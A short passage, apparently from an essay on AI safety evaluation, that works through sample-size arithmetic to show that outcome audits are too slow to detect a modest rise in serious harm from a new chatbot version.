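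Such audits are slow. Suppose 1% of users would come to serious harm within three months, and a new version raises that to 1.5%. Developers would need about 7,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Before they could be reasonably sure of it, about 39 more people would come to serious harm with the new version than with the old one. This makes these audits a poor way to find out whether a bold chatbot is dangerous, though they can show that a cautious one is working.
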